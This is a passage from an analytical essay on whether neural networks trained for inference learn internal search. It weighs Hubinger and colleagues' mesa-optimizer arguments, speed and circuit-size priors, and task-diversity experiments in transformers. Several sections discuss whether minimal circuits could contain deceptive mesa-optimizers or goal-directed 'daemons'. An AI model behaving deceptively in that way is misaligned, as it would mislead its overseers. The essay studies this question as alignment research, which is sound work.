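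OpenAI refuted the hypothesis the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. An algorithm that is faster than exhaustive search in theory can therefore still search exhaustively on every input that fits in a computer.

Another weakness of Premise 1 is that it concerns exact answers, while training tolerates small errors. If every dataset has only ten noise-free examples, the chance that they determine the label of a new 20-bit string is about one in a thousand. A program that always outputs one half then has an amortization error of about 0.001 bits. It is shorter than either program above and performs no inference.

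### Mazes and compressed policies

The parity programs were easy to compare because both are short. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with tasks where a program that doesn't search would be very long. They argue that training is generally biased toward simple algorithms, so when good performance takes a complicated policy, there is pressure to compress the policy. A mesa-optimizer is one way to do this, because the weights need to encode only a way of searching for the policy rather than its every detail.

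Their example is a network that has to output a path through a maze. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes many bits, but an algorithm that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze. For instance, if each turn takes one bit and the solver takes 2,000 bits, the solver is shorter than the list for any path of more than 2,000 turns.

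The comparison depends on the maze being part of the input. The solver reads the layout instead of storing it, just as a PFN reads its dataset. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that compression doesn't favor search on some tasks. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a classifier trained on random noise has no pattern to compress.

The maze example is a good argument that short programs generalize, but a weaker one that they search, because even a short, general maze solver need not search. In a maze without loops, a program can repeatedly fill in dead ends other than the start and finish until only the path remains. This program is about as short as a search, but it never considers a candidate path. Similarly, Gaussian elimination solves noise-free parities without testing candidate answers.

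### Three ways to charge for time

Kolmogorov complexity ranks a program that runs for a second and one that runs for a billion years equally if they have the same length. A trained network has to produce its output in one forward pass, so a more realistic measure would also penalize computation. There are several ways to do this, and they favor different programs.

Levin complexity, after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

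$$Kt(f) = \min_{q \text{ computes } f} \big[\,\text{length}(q) + \log_2 \text{time}(q)\,\big]$$

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to find a program by search. Suppose a search runs all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program of length *l* that needs *t* steps then finishes after about 2ˡ × *t* total steps, and the logarithm of this is *l* + log *t*. Another option is to set a limit on the number of steps and pick the shortest program that finishes within it. A third is circuit size, the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the function. A circuit has no loops, so a computation repeated a million times needs a million copies of the gates.

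Suppose that, in noisy parity, the trainer always uses the same 30 example strings and the same new string, so that only the 30 noisy labels change. The program above still works, but so would a table with a forecast for each of the 2³⁰ possible sets of labels.

A cleverer program exploits the fact that 30 strings of 20 bits contain at least ten combinations that cancel out. Without noise, the matching combinations of labels would add up to zero. Assuming there are exactly ten, which is nearly always the case, the ten sums reveal everything that the labels can show about the errors. The program adds certain labels to get a provisional answer, then looks up the probability that this answer is wrong in a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. The result is the exact posterior probability. With 16 bits per stored number, the costs are roughly:

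| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Levin complexity | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 2²⁰ secrets | 1,100 | 31 million | 1,125 | over 30 million |
| Ten sums and 1,024 stored numbers | 17,500 | 330 | 17,508 | 10,000 |
| Table of 2³⁰ forecasts | 17 billion | 30 | 17 billion | 10 billion |

Search ranks first by a wide margin under Levin's measure. It takes almost 100,000 times as many steps as the stored numbers, but this adds only 17 bits, the equivalent of two characters of code. If programs are capped at 1,000 steps, search is excluded and the ten sums rank first, but search ranks first again when the cap is 100 million. A circuit for the ten sums needs about 3,000 times fewer gates than one for the search.

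The program that wins on circuit size only looks up values among 1,024 stored numbers. The search over possible errors took place earlier, when those numbers were computed. Hubinger and colleagues expect this effect in general. They think a penalty on description length favors mesa-optimizers, while a penalty on time disfavors them because it favors working out heuristics during training and storing them.

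*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a 2022 post by Hubinger, describes a drawback of such stored shortcuts. Suppose a model learns to predict the motion of spheres bouncing in a box, and during training most spheres collide only with their neighbors. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbors, but it fails once the spheres mix. An extreme preference for speed yields a lookup table. A preference for small circuits is less extreme because stored answers also need gates, so circuit size partly measures program length.

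A short program can also require an enormous circuit. Suppose investigators have *n* fingerprints from *n* people and don't know whose is whose. The hypotheses are the possible pairings, and the likelihood of a pairing is the product of the likelihoods of its matches. With a uniform prior, the denominator in Bayes' rule is proportional to the sum of these products over all pairings. This sum is called the permanent of the table of match likelihoods, and a program a few lines long can calculate it.

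In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both proofs and notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. The theorem covers exact computation, but a network only has to approximate the answer, and MCMC can do that in polynomial time when the matrix has no negative entries.

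Program length also doesn't measure how much memory a program needs when it runs. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner of noise-free parities on *n*-bit strings needs exponentially many examples if it has less than *n*²/25 bits of memory. For 1,000-bit strings, that threshold is 40,000 bits, however short the learner's code is.

Some critics of the compression argument conclude that inner search is wasteful. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and computation used on candidates it rejects is unavailable for a better direct policy. Programmers like short code because they have to write and understand it, but that reason doesn't apply to training. How strongly gradient descent favors short programs, if it does, is a separate question.

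Defenders reply that a network could learn heuristics that pick out a few promising candidates and evaluate only those, instead of searching exhaustively. The best Go and chess programs at the time of Hubinger and colleagues' paper similarly combined tree search with learned heuristics. The parity example supports the critics when a problem recurs in nearly the same form, but less so if the strings also change from dataset to dataset, because the 1,024 stored numbers are correct for only one set of strings.

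### Can the smallest circuit contain a search?

The literature on what a penalty on computation rules out began with *Open question* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. He suspected that it could not, because a daemon uses gates to reason about whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict.

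This intuition is hard to prove, partly because "daemon" has no precise definition. A daemon's reasoning might also be so entangled with the useful computation, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. Hubinger and colleagues later made a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

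A few months after that, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that penalizing computation would not guarantee safety. His main example is a set of tasks such as classifying an image according to given training data, which is what a PFN does. The argument goes as follows:

1. A lookup table gets larger with every task added to the set, while a learning algorithm costs about the same for each one. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit therefore contains a learning algorithm.
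2. This algorithm searches for a model that fits the data it receives. The quickest search finds the models that are easiest to find, which are probably simple ones and need not be fast.
3. If the model it finds for some task is deceptive, the circuit as a whole behaves deceptively on that task, although no smaller circuit would do.

Commenters objected most to the first step. One critic asked why the fastest program would learn a good policy when it could have the policy built in, for instance as nested rules that identify the task and then run the right response. Hubinger gave the example of minimizing an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He thought it would be hard to do better than gradient descent on a large enough set of such functions. The critic conceded that a simple lookup table would lose on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected very good heuristics to beat learning.

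Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single combined task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The case for inner search therefore depends on the informal first step.

Parities show how much that step depends on the tasks. When the strings are fixed, storing 1,024 numbers takes far fewer gates than search. When the strings vary but the labels are free of noise, the lookup table fails, as Hubinger predicts, but elimination solves the task without search. Every known method requires a lot of computation only when the strings vary and the labels are noisy, and even then nobody has proved that the smallest circuit searches. The third step could not apply in any of these cases, because a parity only adds up bits and cannot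 deceive anyone. That step would require hypotheses rich enough to include programs that plan.

Later work has developed the opposing case. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that deceptive programs must spend computation planning their deception, so training that favors fast programs may select against them. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* surveys such proposals and warns that many of the arguments lack formal proofs and that it is unclear how well they apply to neural networks.

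## How task diversity shifts work from training to inference

Premise 2 holds that diverse tasks push the network toward a general inference procedure. Training can perfect the answer to each dataset if only ten can ever occur, but if almost every dataset is new, the network has to work out an answer when it sees the data.

### A budget for optimization

Hubinger and colleagues make the stronger claim that diversity favors internal search, and support it with a simple mathematical model that measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They assume that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can supply them when it runs on a particular case.

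The model has four quantities:

- *N* is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- *P* is the optimization power that training applies, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization power that the trained network applies to whichever instance it faces.
- *f*(*x*) is the number of bits that training has to spend to get a network capable of *x*.

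The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning. Training has to divide them among *N* instances, whereas the network can use all of its *x* bits on the instance in front of it. The best choice is therefore

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P$$

Raising *x* by one bit helps with every instance, so it is worthwhile until the next bit costs more than *N* bits of training.

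Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. If *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* is 10,000 bits, each further bit uses more of *P* than the last. The expression is then highest at *x* = *N*/2, but *x* cannot exceed 100, because 100² uses all of *P*.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Tuning bits per instance | Total | Total if *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
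| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, the network's own optimization hardly matters. From 200 instances on, it does everything.

Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Natural selection had to divide its tuning of plants across a wide range of conditions, so plants have fairly simple policies, but animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in each situation. If the model is right, training AI systems on narrow tasks would be one precaution, because it keeps *N* small.

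The result depends on the shape of *f*. If each additional bit at run time doubles the number of bits required, so that *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ, a budget of 10,000 bits yields at most about 13 bits at run time. With 100 instances, the network would then supply only about 7 of 106 bits.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Suppose this part takes 5,000 bits, so that *f*(*x*) = 5,000 + *x*² for any *x* above zero. The best *x* then stays at zero up to 141 instances and jumps to about 71 just beyond that. A gradual increase in diversity could therefore suddenly change which kind of network is best.

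### What counts as a different instance

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say many of its assumptions are questionable. For networks that infer posteriors, the most important assumption is that every instance needs its own policy.

Laplace's rule gives the right forecast for all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin flips, so *N* is 1. The best *x* is then half a bit, and practically all of the 10,000 bits go to perfecting one rule during training. If each sequence counted as a separate instance, the entire budget would go to optimization at run time. More generally, if instances fall into families and one policy works for every instance in a family, *N* is the number of families.

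It is not always easy to decide what belongs to a family, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is somewhat vague. For example, one environment might have the same broad features everywhere but random details, while another has two very different kinds of instance, each fairly uniform. It isn't clear which has the larger *N*.

Datasets drawn from one prior share that prior and the likelihood, but differ in the hypothesis that produced them and in random variation. Storing a single program with the prior, the likelihood and a short loop is enough to cover them all, but the computation needed for each dataset depends on the problem. For coins and noise-free parities, a fast rule handles any dataset. For noisy parities whose string changes between datasets, nobody knows a fast rule, and most of the work has to be done anew each time.

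A commenter on the 2019 paper proposed a game with the same property. In its one-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds either A or B on each of ten moves. After every move, a hash function scrambles the string, and nobody knows how to predict the result without running the function. The player wins if the final string begins with a 1 in binary. Heuristics seem useless here, so a program that relies on them should win about half its games. A program that can try out ten random sequences of moves before playing will find a winning one 99.9% of the time. Search helps because the instances have no pattern that a method using less compute could exploit. Variety alone does not explain the benefit, since one simple rule generates every instance of the game.

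A PFN might therefore be in either situation, even though it trains on millions of datasets that never repeat. Which one depends on whether its prior allows a rule that takes little compute. The proposed Scientist AI would have to handle causal theories of every kind, so its *N* could be very large even if each family had its own formula.

The model also assumes that *f* does not depend on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. A critic in the online discussion thought this was plainly wrong for realistic optimizers, which need built-in knowledge of their domain to avoid redoing work that training has already done. For instance, finding the longest path through a graph is hard in general but easy if the graph is directed and has no cycles, so a good optimizer exploits the graph's structure.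 A coauthor replied that environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer for them. The critic had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

If the training effort *f* needed to build an optimizer grows in proportion to the number of instances *N*, so that *f* = *Nx*², the best amount of run-time optimization, *x*, is half a bit whether *N* is 10 or 10,000. Greater task diversity then does not favor more optimization at run time.

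The formula also limits *x* only by the training budget, but Hubinger and colleagues note that there must be another limit because a trained network has finite computing power. Suppose a forward pass allows at most 20 bits and *f* is again *x*². With 100 instances, tuning supplies 96 bits and the network supplies 20. Tuning remains the larger part until *N* reaches 480. With 1,000 instances, the total is about 30 bits, compared with 100 without the limit. With such a limit, diversity may simply make the network worse at its task.

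Finally, counting bits does not distinguish search from other ways of reaching an answer. In a noise-free parity puzzle, every example that adds information rules out half of the remaining secrets, so 20 such examples supply 20 bits. Gaussian elimination uses all 20 bits without testing any candidate secrets. A large *x* means the network narrows down its answer at run time, which general inference does by definition. So even if all its assumptions held, the model would support premise 2 but not the claim that diversity favors search.

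### Regression with a limited set of tasks

The model predicts that a network should rely on what it learned about each training task if there were few tasks, but not if there were many. This is easy to test, and *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) began a line of experiments that vary the number of tasks.

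In the experiment, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers, the vector **w**. Each example consists of an input vector **x** and a target *y*, which is **w** · **x** plus random noise. A transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from its input and the examples before it. Before training, the experimenters draw *M* task vectors from a normal distribution and fix them. Every training sequence uses one of these vectors, chosen at random, with fresh inputs and noise, so tasks recur during training but with new examples each time.

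An advantage of this setup is that the exact Bayesian answer is known for two different priors. If only the *M* training tasks are possible, the best estimate of **w** is an average of the stored vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{seen}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{w}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)^2$$

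Here σ² is the variance of the noise and *E*ᵢ is the total squared error of task *i* on the examples so far. If instead every vector from the normal distribution is possible, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a slight pull toward zero:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}$$

The rows of *X* are the inputs, **y** lists their targets, and *I* is the identity matrix.

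The two estimates can be far apart. In one dimension, a task is just the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the only slopes in training were −1, 0.5 and 2, and the network is given the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) from a line with slope 1.5, with σ² = 0.25. The stored slope 2 fits these points far better than the other two, so the weighted average is 2.00. Ridge regression gives 8/5.25, or 1.52. At *x* = 3, where the true value is 4.5, the weighted average predicts 6.0 and ridge regression predicts 4.6.

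Raventós and colleagues found that with up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, performing nearly optimally on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. On new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks, a transformer trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the weighted average but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

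The shift looks gradual when the total amount of training is fixed. To test for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues held the number of tasks constant and trained on more sequences from each. The extra training made the transformer's predictions less like ridge regression when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but more like it from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on.

This is surprising because the weighted average is the exact posterior prediction for the training data. The proof for log loss has a counterpart for the squared error used here, so no predictor can do better on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer's training loss was therefore slightly higher than the weighted average's, but its predictions were much better on tasks it had never seen.

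To test whether the transformer hadn't trained long enough to learn so many tasks, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They also tested whether the transformer had stored all the tasks, but only roughly. They compared it with a weighted average that blurs each stored task by whatever amount works best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

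The threshold also grew slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of stored tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the dimension, but the transformer handled new tasks with far less coverage.

When the amount of training is fixed, adding tasks also leaves less data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* separates these two effects and attributes a similar switch to the shrinking data per task, not the number of tasks. This agrees with the toy model, in which tuning contributes at most *P*/*N* bits per instance. All the networks switched, but larger ones switched later, at about 390 tasks for the widest and 32 for the narrowest. But data per task can't be the whole explanation, because above the threshold Raventós and colleagues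 found, more data per task moved the transformer further from the weighted average.

Gibson and colleagues also found a threshold, at about 94 tasks, in transformers trained on Markov chains with ten symbols. Near that number, some networks memorized the training tasks and others generalized, with few in between, even though they differed only in their random starting point. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes competing explanations for such thresholds, based on the complexity of the solutions or on how fast each one forms. It also reports that some networks later go back to memorizing.

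A PFN with a continuous prior draws a new hypothesis for every simulated dataset, so its training corresponds to an unlimited number of tasks. It has no stored list of tasks to use, and the general solution also has the lowest training loss. The experiments suggest that this is more diversity than a problem like linear regression needs, since tens of thousands of tasks are enough there.

### Thresholds that can be calculated

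The experiments show where the switch happens in particular networks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) studies a much simpler network on the same kind of regression to derive where the switch happens mathematically. The network multiplies each input by its target, averages the results, and applies a learned matrix to the average to estimate **w**. (It also has a minor term that depends on the average squared target.) Training only has to find the matrix.

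They measured generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by the number of dimensions. In the limit of very large problems with long sequences, ample training data and no noise, this gap is

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} 1 - \kappa & \text{if } \kappa < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1 \end{cases}$$

in units where always guessing zero has an error of 1. In 100 dimensions, the gap would be about 0.5 with 50 tasks, 0.1 with 90 and zero with more than 100. The reason is that it takes at least 100 vectors to span 100 dimensions, and with fewer tasks the training data contain nothing about the directions that are missing. For shorter sequences, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ once κ is large. For the weighted average over stored tasks, it shrinks so slowly that an acceptable error on new tasks requires exponentially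 many of them.

This switch differs somewhat from the one in the transformer experiments. The simple network cannot store a list of tasks and compare them with the data, so "memorizing" here means its matrix is skewed toward the training tasks. That would explain why its threshold is so much lower. In eight dimensions, κ = 1 means eight tasks, while the transformer needed over 16,000. The theory explains when training gives a formula the right coefficients, but it explains less about why a network that could store the tasks would stop doing so. However, Lu and colleagues found that their predictions about how the required diversity grows with dimension also held for full transformers.

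In a sequel, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) allowed the tasks to have structure. The threshold is then the number of directions in which the training tasks vary. If tasks in 80 dimensions vary in only 40 directions, the transition comes at 40 tasks, not 80. This makes precise the point about families, that the number of training tasks has to be large compared with the number of ways they differ.

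Where this threshold falls does not depend on which tasks the network faces later, but the network's errors do. According to Letey and colleagues' formula, the network never learns directions that are absent from training, however many tasks it sees. They also found cases where adding training tasks made the network worse on the test tasks, because the two sets emphasized different directions. The network learns a procedure that is general for the family of tasks it trained on, but that family may not include the tasks it faces later.

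Full transformers can generalize somewhat further. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues varied how much of the space of possible tasks the training set covered, rather than only the number of tasks. With enough coverage, the transformers generalized to the entire space, and the same happened in some nonlinear problems. This is consistent with the result about missing directions, because Letey and colleagues describe these tasks as coming from portions of a sphere, and even a small patch contains vectors that together span all the sphere's dimensions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives another reason to expect shared structure to help. In its analysis, networks first learn what the tasks have in common, then learn the differences much more quickly.

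*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) gives an exact solution for how the weights of a similar one-layer network change during training, for networks and datasets of ordinary size. Its main example has ten dimensions, 100 examples in each prompt, and a different task for each training prompt. With ten training prompts, the training loss falls almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rises. With 100 training prompts, the loss on new tasks falls throughout training.

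These curves show the two outcomes clearly, but they don't isolate the effect of task diversity. Because every prompt brings a new task, going from 10 tasks to 100 also multiplies the data by ten. The network has 110 weights to learn, so ten prompts leave most of them undetermined, and ordinary overfitting could produce the same curves. Bai and Huang say the change is not strictly a phase transition, which would require a limit of infinite size.

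Two papers from October 2026 go beyond linear regression. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a diversity threshold for documents generated from mixtures of topics, which are a little closer to language. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) considers tasks in which the target is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. With the number of prompts fixed at 1.2 million, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. The gap narrowed partly because performance on the training tasks got worse when the learner's features were fixed, but mainly because performance on new tasks improved when the learner could adapt its features.

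### What the networks switched to

The evidence for premise 2 is therefore good, at least for simple task families. With enough training tasks, networks stop relying on those particular tasks and learn something that works for the whole family, even though this sometimes results in a higher training loss. But the details of the experiments suggest that the networks don't learn to search.

Ridge regression has a closed form, so it computes **w** without considering candidate values. For eight dimensions, it computes an 8 × 8 table of sums and eight further sums from the examples, then solves eight linear equations. The weighted average over stored tasks, by contrast, is a standard form of hypothesis search, with the stored tasks as its candidates. As the tasks became more diverse, the transformers' predictions moved away from those of the weighted average and toward those of ridge regression.

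A network's predictions alone don't establish which algorithm it used. A search over a fine enough grid of vectors would match ridge regression's predictions, and so would enough gradient steps toward the best fit. Lu and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several algorithms that full transformers might use for linear regression but have not agreed on one. Some of these are forms of gradient descent, which is at most a limited form of search.

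For Markov chains, some evidence comes from inside the networks. Gibson and colleagues' memorizing transformers, which were trained on few chains, use an internal vector to identify the chain that generated a sequence. The researchers replaced this vector, as a network read a sequence from one chain, with the vector from another chain's sequence, and the network then predicted according to the second chain. Further analysis showed that the vector represents the posterior over the stored chains. This meets much of the test for hypothesis search, although the network computes the vector by averaging over the sequence and does not visibly try one chain after another.

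The transformers trained on many chains have the counting circuit instead. So in the one case where researchers have traced the circuits on both sides of the threshold, training on more chains replaced inference over a list of hypotheses with counting.

Linear regression and Markov chains have simple formulas for the optimal prediction, and results might differ for a task family without one. Raventós and colleagues partly tested this by drawing the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, for which the exact estimate has no formula as simple as ridge regression. Above the threshold, the transformer still came close to the optimal predictions. This shows that generality does not depend on having such a simple formula. However, the experiment compared only predictions, so the network might have used an approximate formula, a set of heuristics or some kind of search.

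Even if diversity led a network to search, the network might still perform poorly on new tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to generalize well because it can find the best action for each instance individually. A commenter on the paper replied that this works only if the system can correctly identify its options, predict their outcomes and judge how good those outcomes would be, and that it is very unclear whether a learned optimizer could do all three. Hypothesis search similarly needs a suitable set of candidates, a correct likelihood and a reasonable prior. For example, the search over nine coin biases has no suitable candidate for a coin that lands heads 970 times in 1,000. It forecasts 0.900, the highest bias on its list, while Laplace's rule gives 0.969.

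## Whether large networks are still pushed toward short solutions

Premise 3 is that large networks still favor short maps from datasets to posteriors, although they have room for long ones. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. The diet networks of Parnell and colleagues, for example, have 17.4 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is 278 million bits, while a table with a 16-bit forecast for every sequence of 20 coin flips takes about 17 million. If a network has room for the whole table, replacing it with a formula seems to bring no benefit.

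The training loss doesn't reward short solutions either. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts ordinary training with an objective that would. The minimum description length principle picks the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where |*H*| is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and |*D*:*H*| is the number needed to write down the data with its help. The log loss is the second term, and ordinary training minimizes only that. Any pressure toward short maps therefore has to come from limits on the network, from the way its weights encode functions, or from the training process.

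### Capacity, volume and the path of training

A network too small to store the answers has to do something else. In Bai and Huang's small one-layer network, for example, training error rises as the number of tasks grows. This pressure weakens as networks get larger, so it can't support premise 3 on its own.

Another kind of pressure can persist in large networks, because some functions can be computed by far more settings of the weights than others. Suppose a tiny network has 40 one-bit weights. One function needs ten of them to have particular values and leaves the other 30 free, while another needs all 40 to have particular values. Random weights then compute the first function about once in a thousand tries and the second about once in a trillion. If both functions fit the data perfectly, trying random weights until some fit would almost certainly produce the first.

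Real networks seem to behave similarly. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the probability that random weights compute a given function varies by orders of magnitude, and there is evidence that it falls exponentially with the function's complexity. This tendency to favor simple functions is called simplicity bias. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a direct test called Guess & Check, an algorithm that draws random weights until the training loss is low enough. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The method is impractical for harder tasks, since a solution with a probability of one in a trillion takes a trillion draws on average to find.

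In this research, a "simple" function is one with regular outputs. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how far a standard compression method can shrink a function's list of outputs. A function with a short program can still score as very complex. The hash function in the game described earlier does, because its outputs look random to any ordinary compressor. A bias toward regular outputs is therefore weaker support for learned search than a bias toward short programs would be, because search helps most when the answers look irregular.

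The path of training can also matter, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and may reach one solution long before another. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* summarizes evidence that gradient descent learns simpler functions first. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, for linear models, gradient descent always converges to a solution with small weights. The same paper describes a network that fits noisy data perfectly as the sum of two functions, a simple one that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" one that passes through the individual data points. The network's complete function still has a long description, because the spikes record the noise.

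### A price on complexity

The experiments on task diversity can help distinguish these sources of pressure. With enough training tasks, transformers learned ridge regression, although a weighted average over the stored tasks would have had a lower training loss. So something other than the loss must have favored the general solution.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on linear regression and two other problems. In the first of these, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. In the second, it reads a list of noisy items with labels, then labels another noisy copy of one of them. Like Raventós and colleagues, they varied the number of training tasks.

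They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. In regression, the memorizing predictor is a weighted average over stored tasks, and the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. For urns, the memorizing predictor compares the balls seen so far with every stored urn. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type and rescales the counts to sum to one, which is Laplace's rule extended to more than two outcomes. In the labeling problem, the memorizing predictor outputs the item's stored label without using the list, while the generalizing predictor copies the label from the closest matches in the list.

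The switch from memorizing to generalizing appeared in all three problems as the number of tasks grew. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers generalized at first and later went back to memorizing, so they got worse at new tasks as training continued. Researchers call this transient generalization.

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. Before training, a predictor has a probability proportional to 2 to the power −*K*^β, where *K* is its estimated Kolmogorov complexity. Training then supplies evidence for whichever predictor has the lower loss. After *N* training steps, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

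$$\log\frac{p(\text{mem})}{p(\text{gen})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the complexity penalty, ln 2 × (*K*_mem^β − *K*_gen^β). The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, because networks learn less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would. The transformer's predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

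Wurgaft and colleagues estimated *K* by running several compression programs on each predictor's code and data and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's data include all the stored tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same.

Early in training the penalty dominates, which favors the generalizing predictor unless there are very few tasks. The evidence for memorizing keeps growing and eventually outweighs the penalty. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

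$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For instance, if α is 0.5, doubling the penalty makes the switch come four times later. Adding tasks also shrinks Δ*L*, and if the penalty doubles while Δ*L* halves, the switch comes 16 times later. A network with many training tasks might therefore generalize throughout any practical amount of training.

The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for 72 combinations of problem, layer width, sequence length and dimension, each covering 11 training runs. The formula matched the transformers' predictions with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, where 1 is a perfect match. Average agreement was 0.92 in the labeling problem, and average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. Removing any one parameter made the fit worse. Without β, for example, the penalty on complexity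 was much too harsh.

This is good evidence for a trade-off, but it doesn't show that a preference for short programs causes it. The formula assumes such a preference, and a general solution that was faster to learn might produce similar curves. The complexity estimate also failed in three versions of the labeling problem, where the researchers had to multiply the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to get a good fit. They say a crucial limitation is their assumption of a simple relation between a program's length and how hard it is to implement in a transformer.

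Another of their findings counts against premise 3. When they widened the transformers' layers, the networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Even a small drop in β has a large effect. If the memorizing predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalizing one 1,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from about 47 to 17. With α at 0.5, the switch to memorizing would then come about eight times sooner. If the trend continues, very large networks would be under little pressure of this kind.

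### Measuring complexity by volume

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also explains transient generalization as a trade-off, but it measures complexity in the trained network instead of in a program that imitates it. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights make the same predictions.

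The measure describes the volume of good settings around a solution. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the solution's. As ε gets small, the volume shrinks approximately as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

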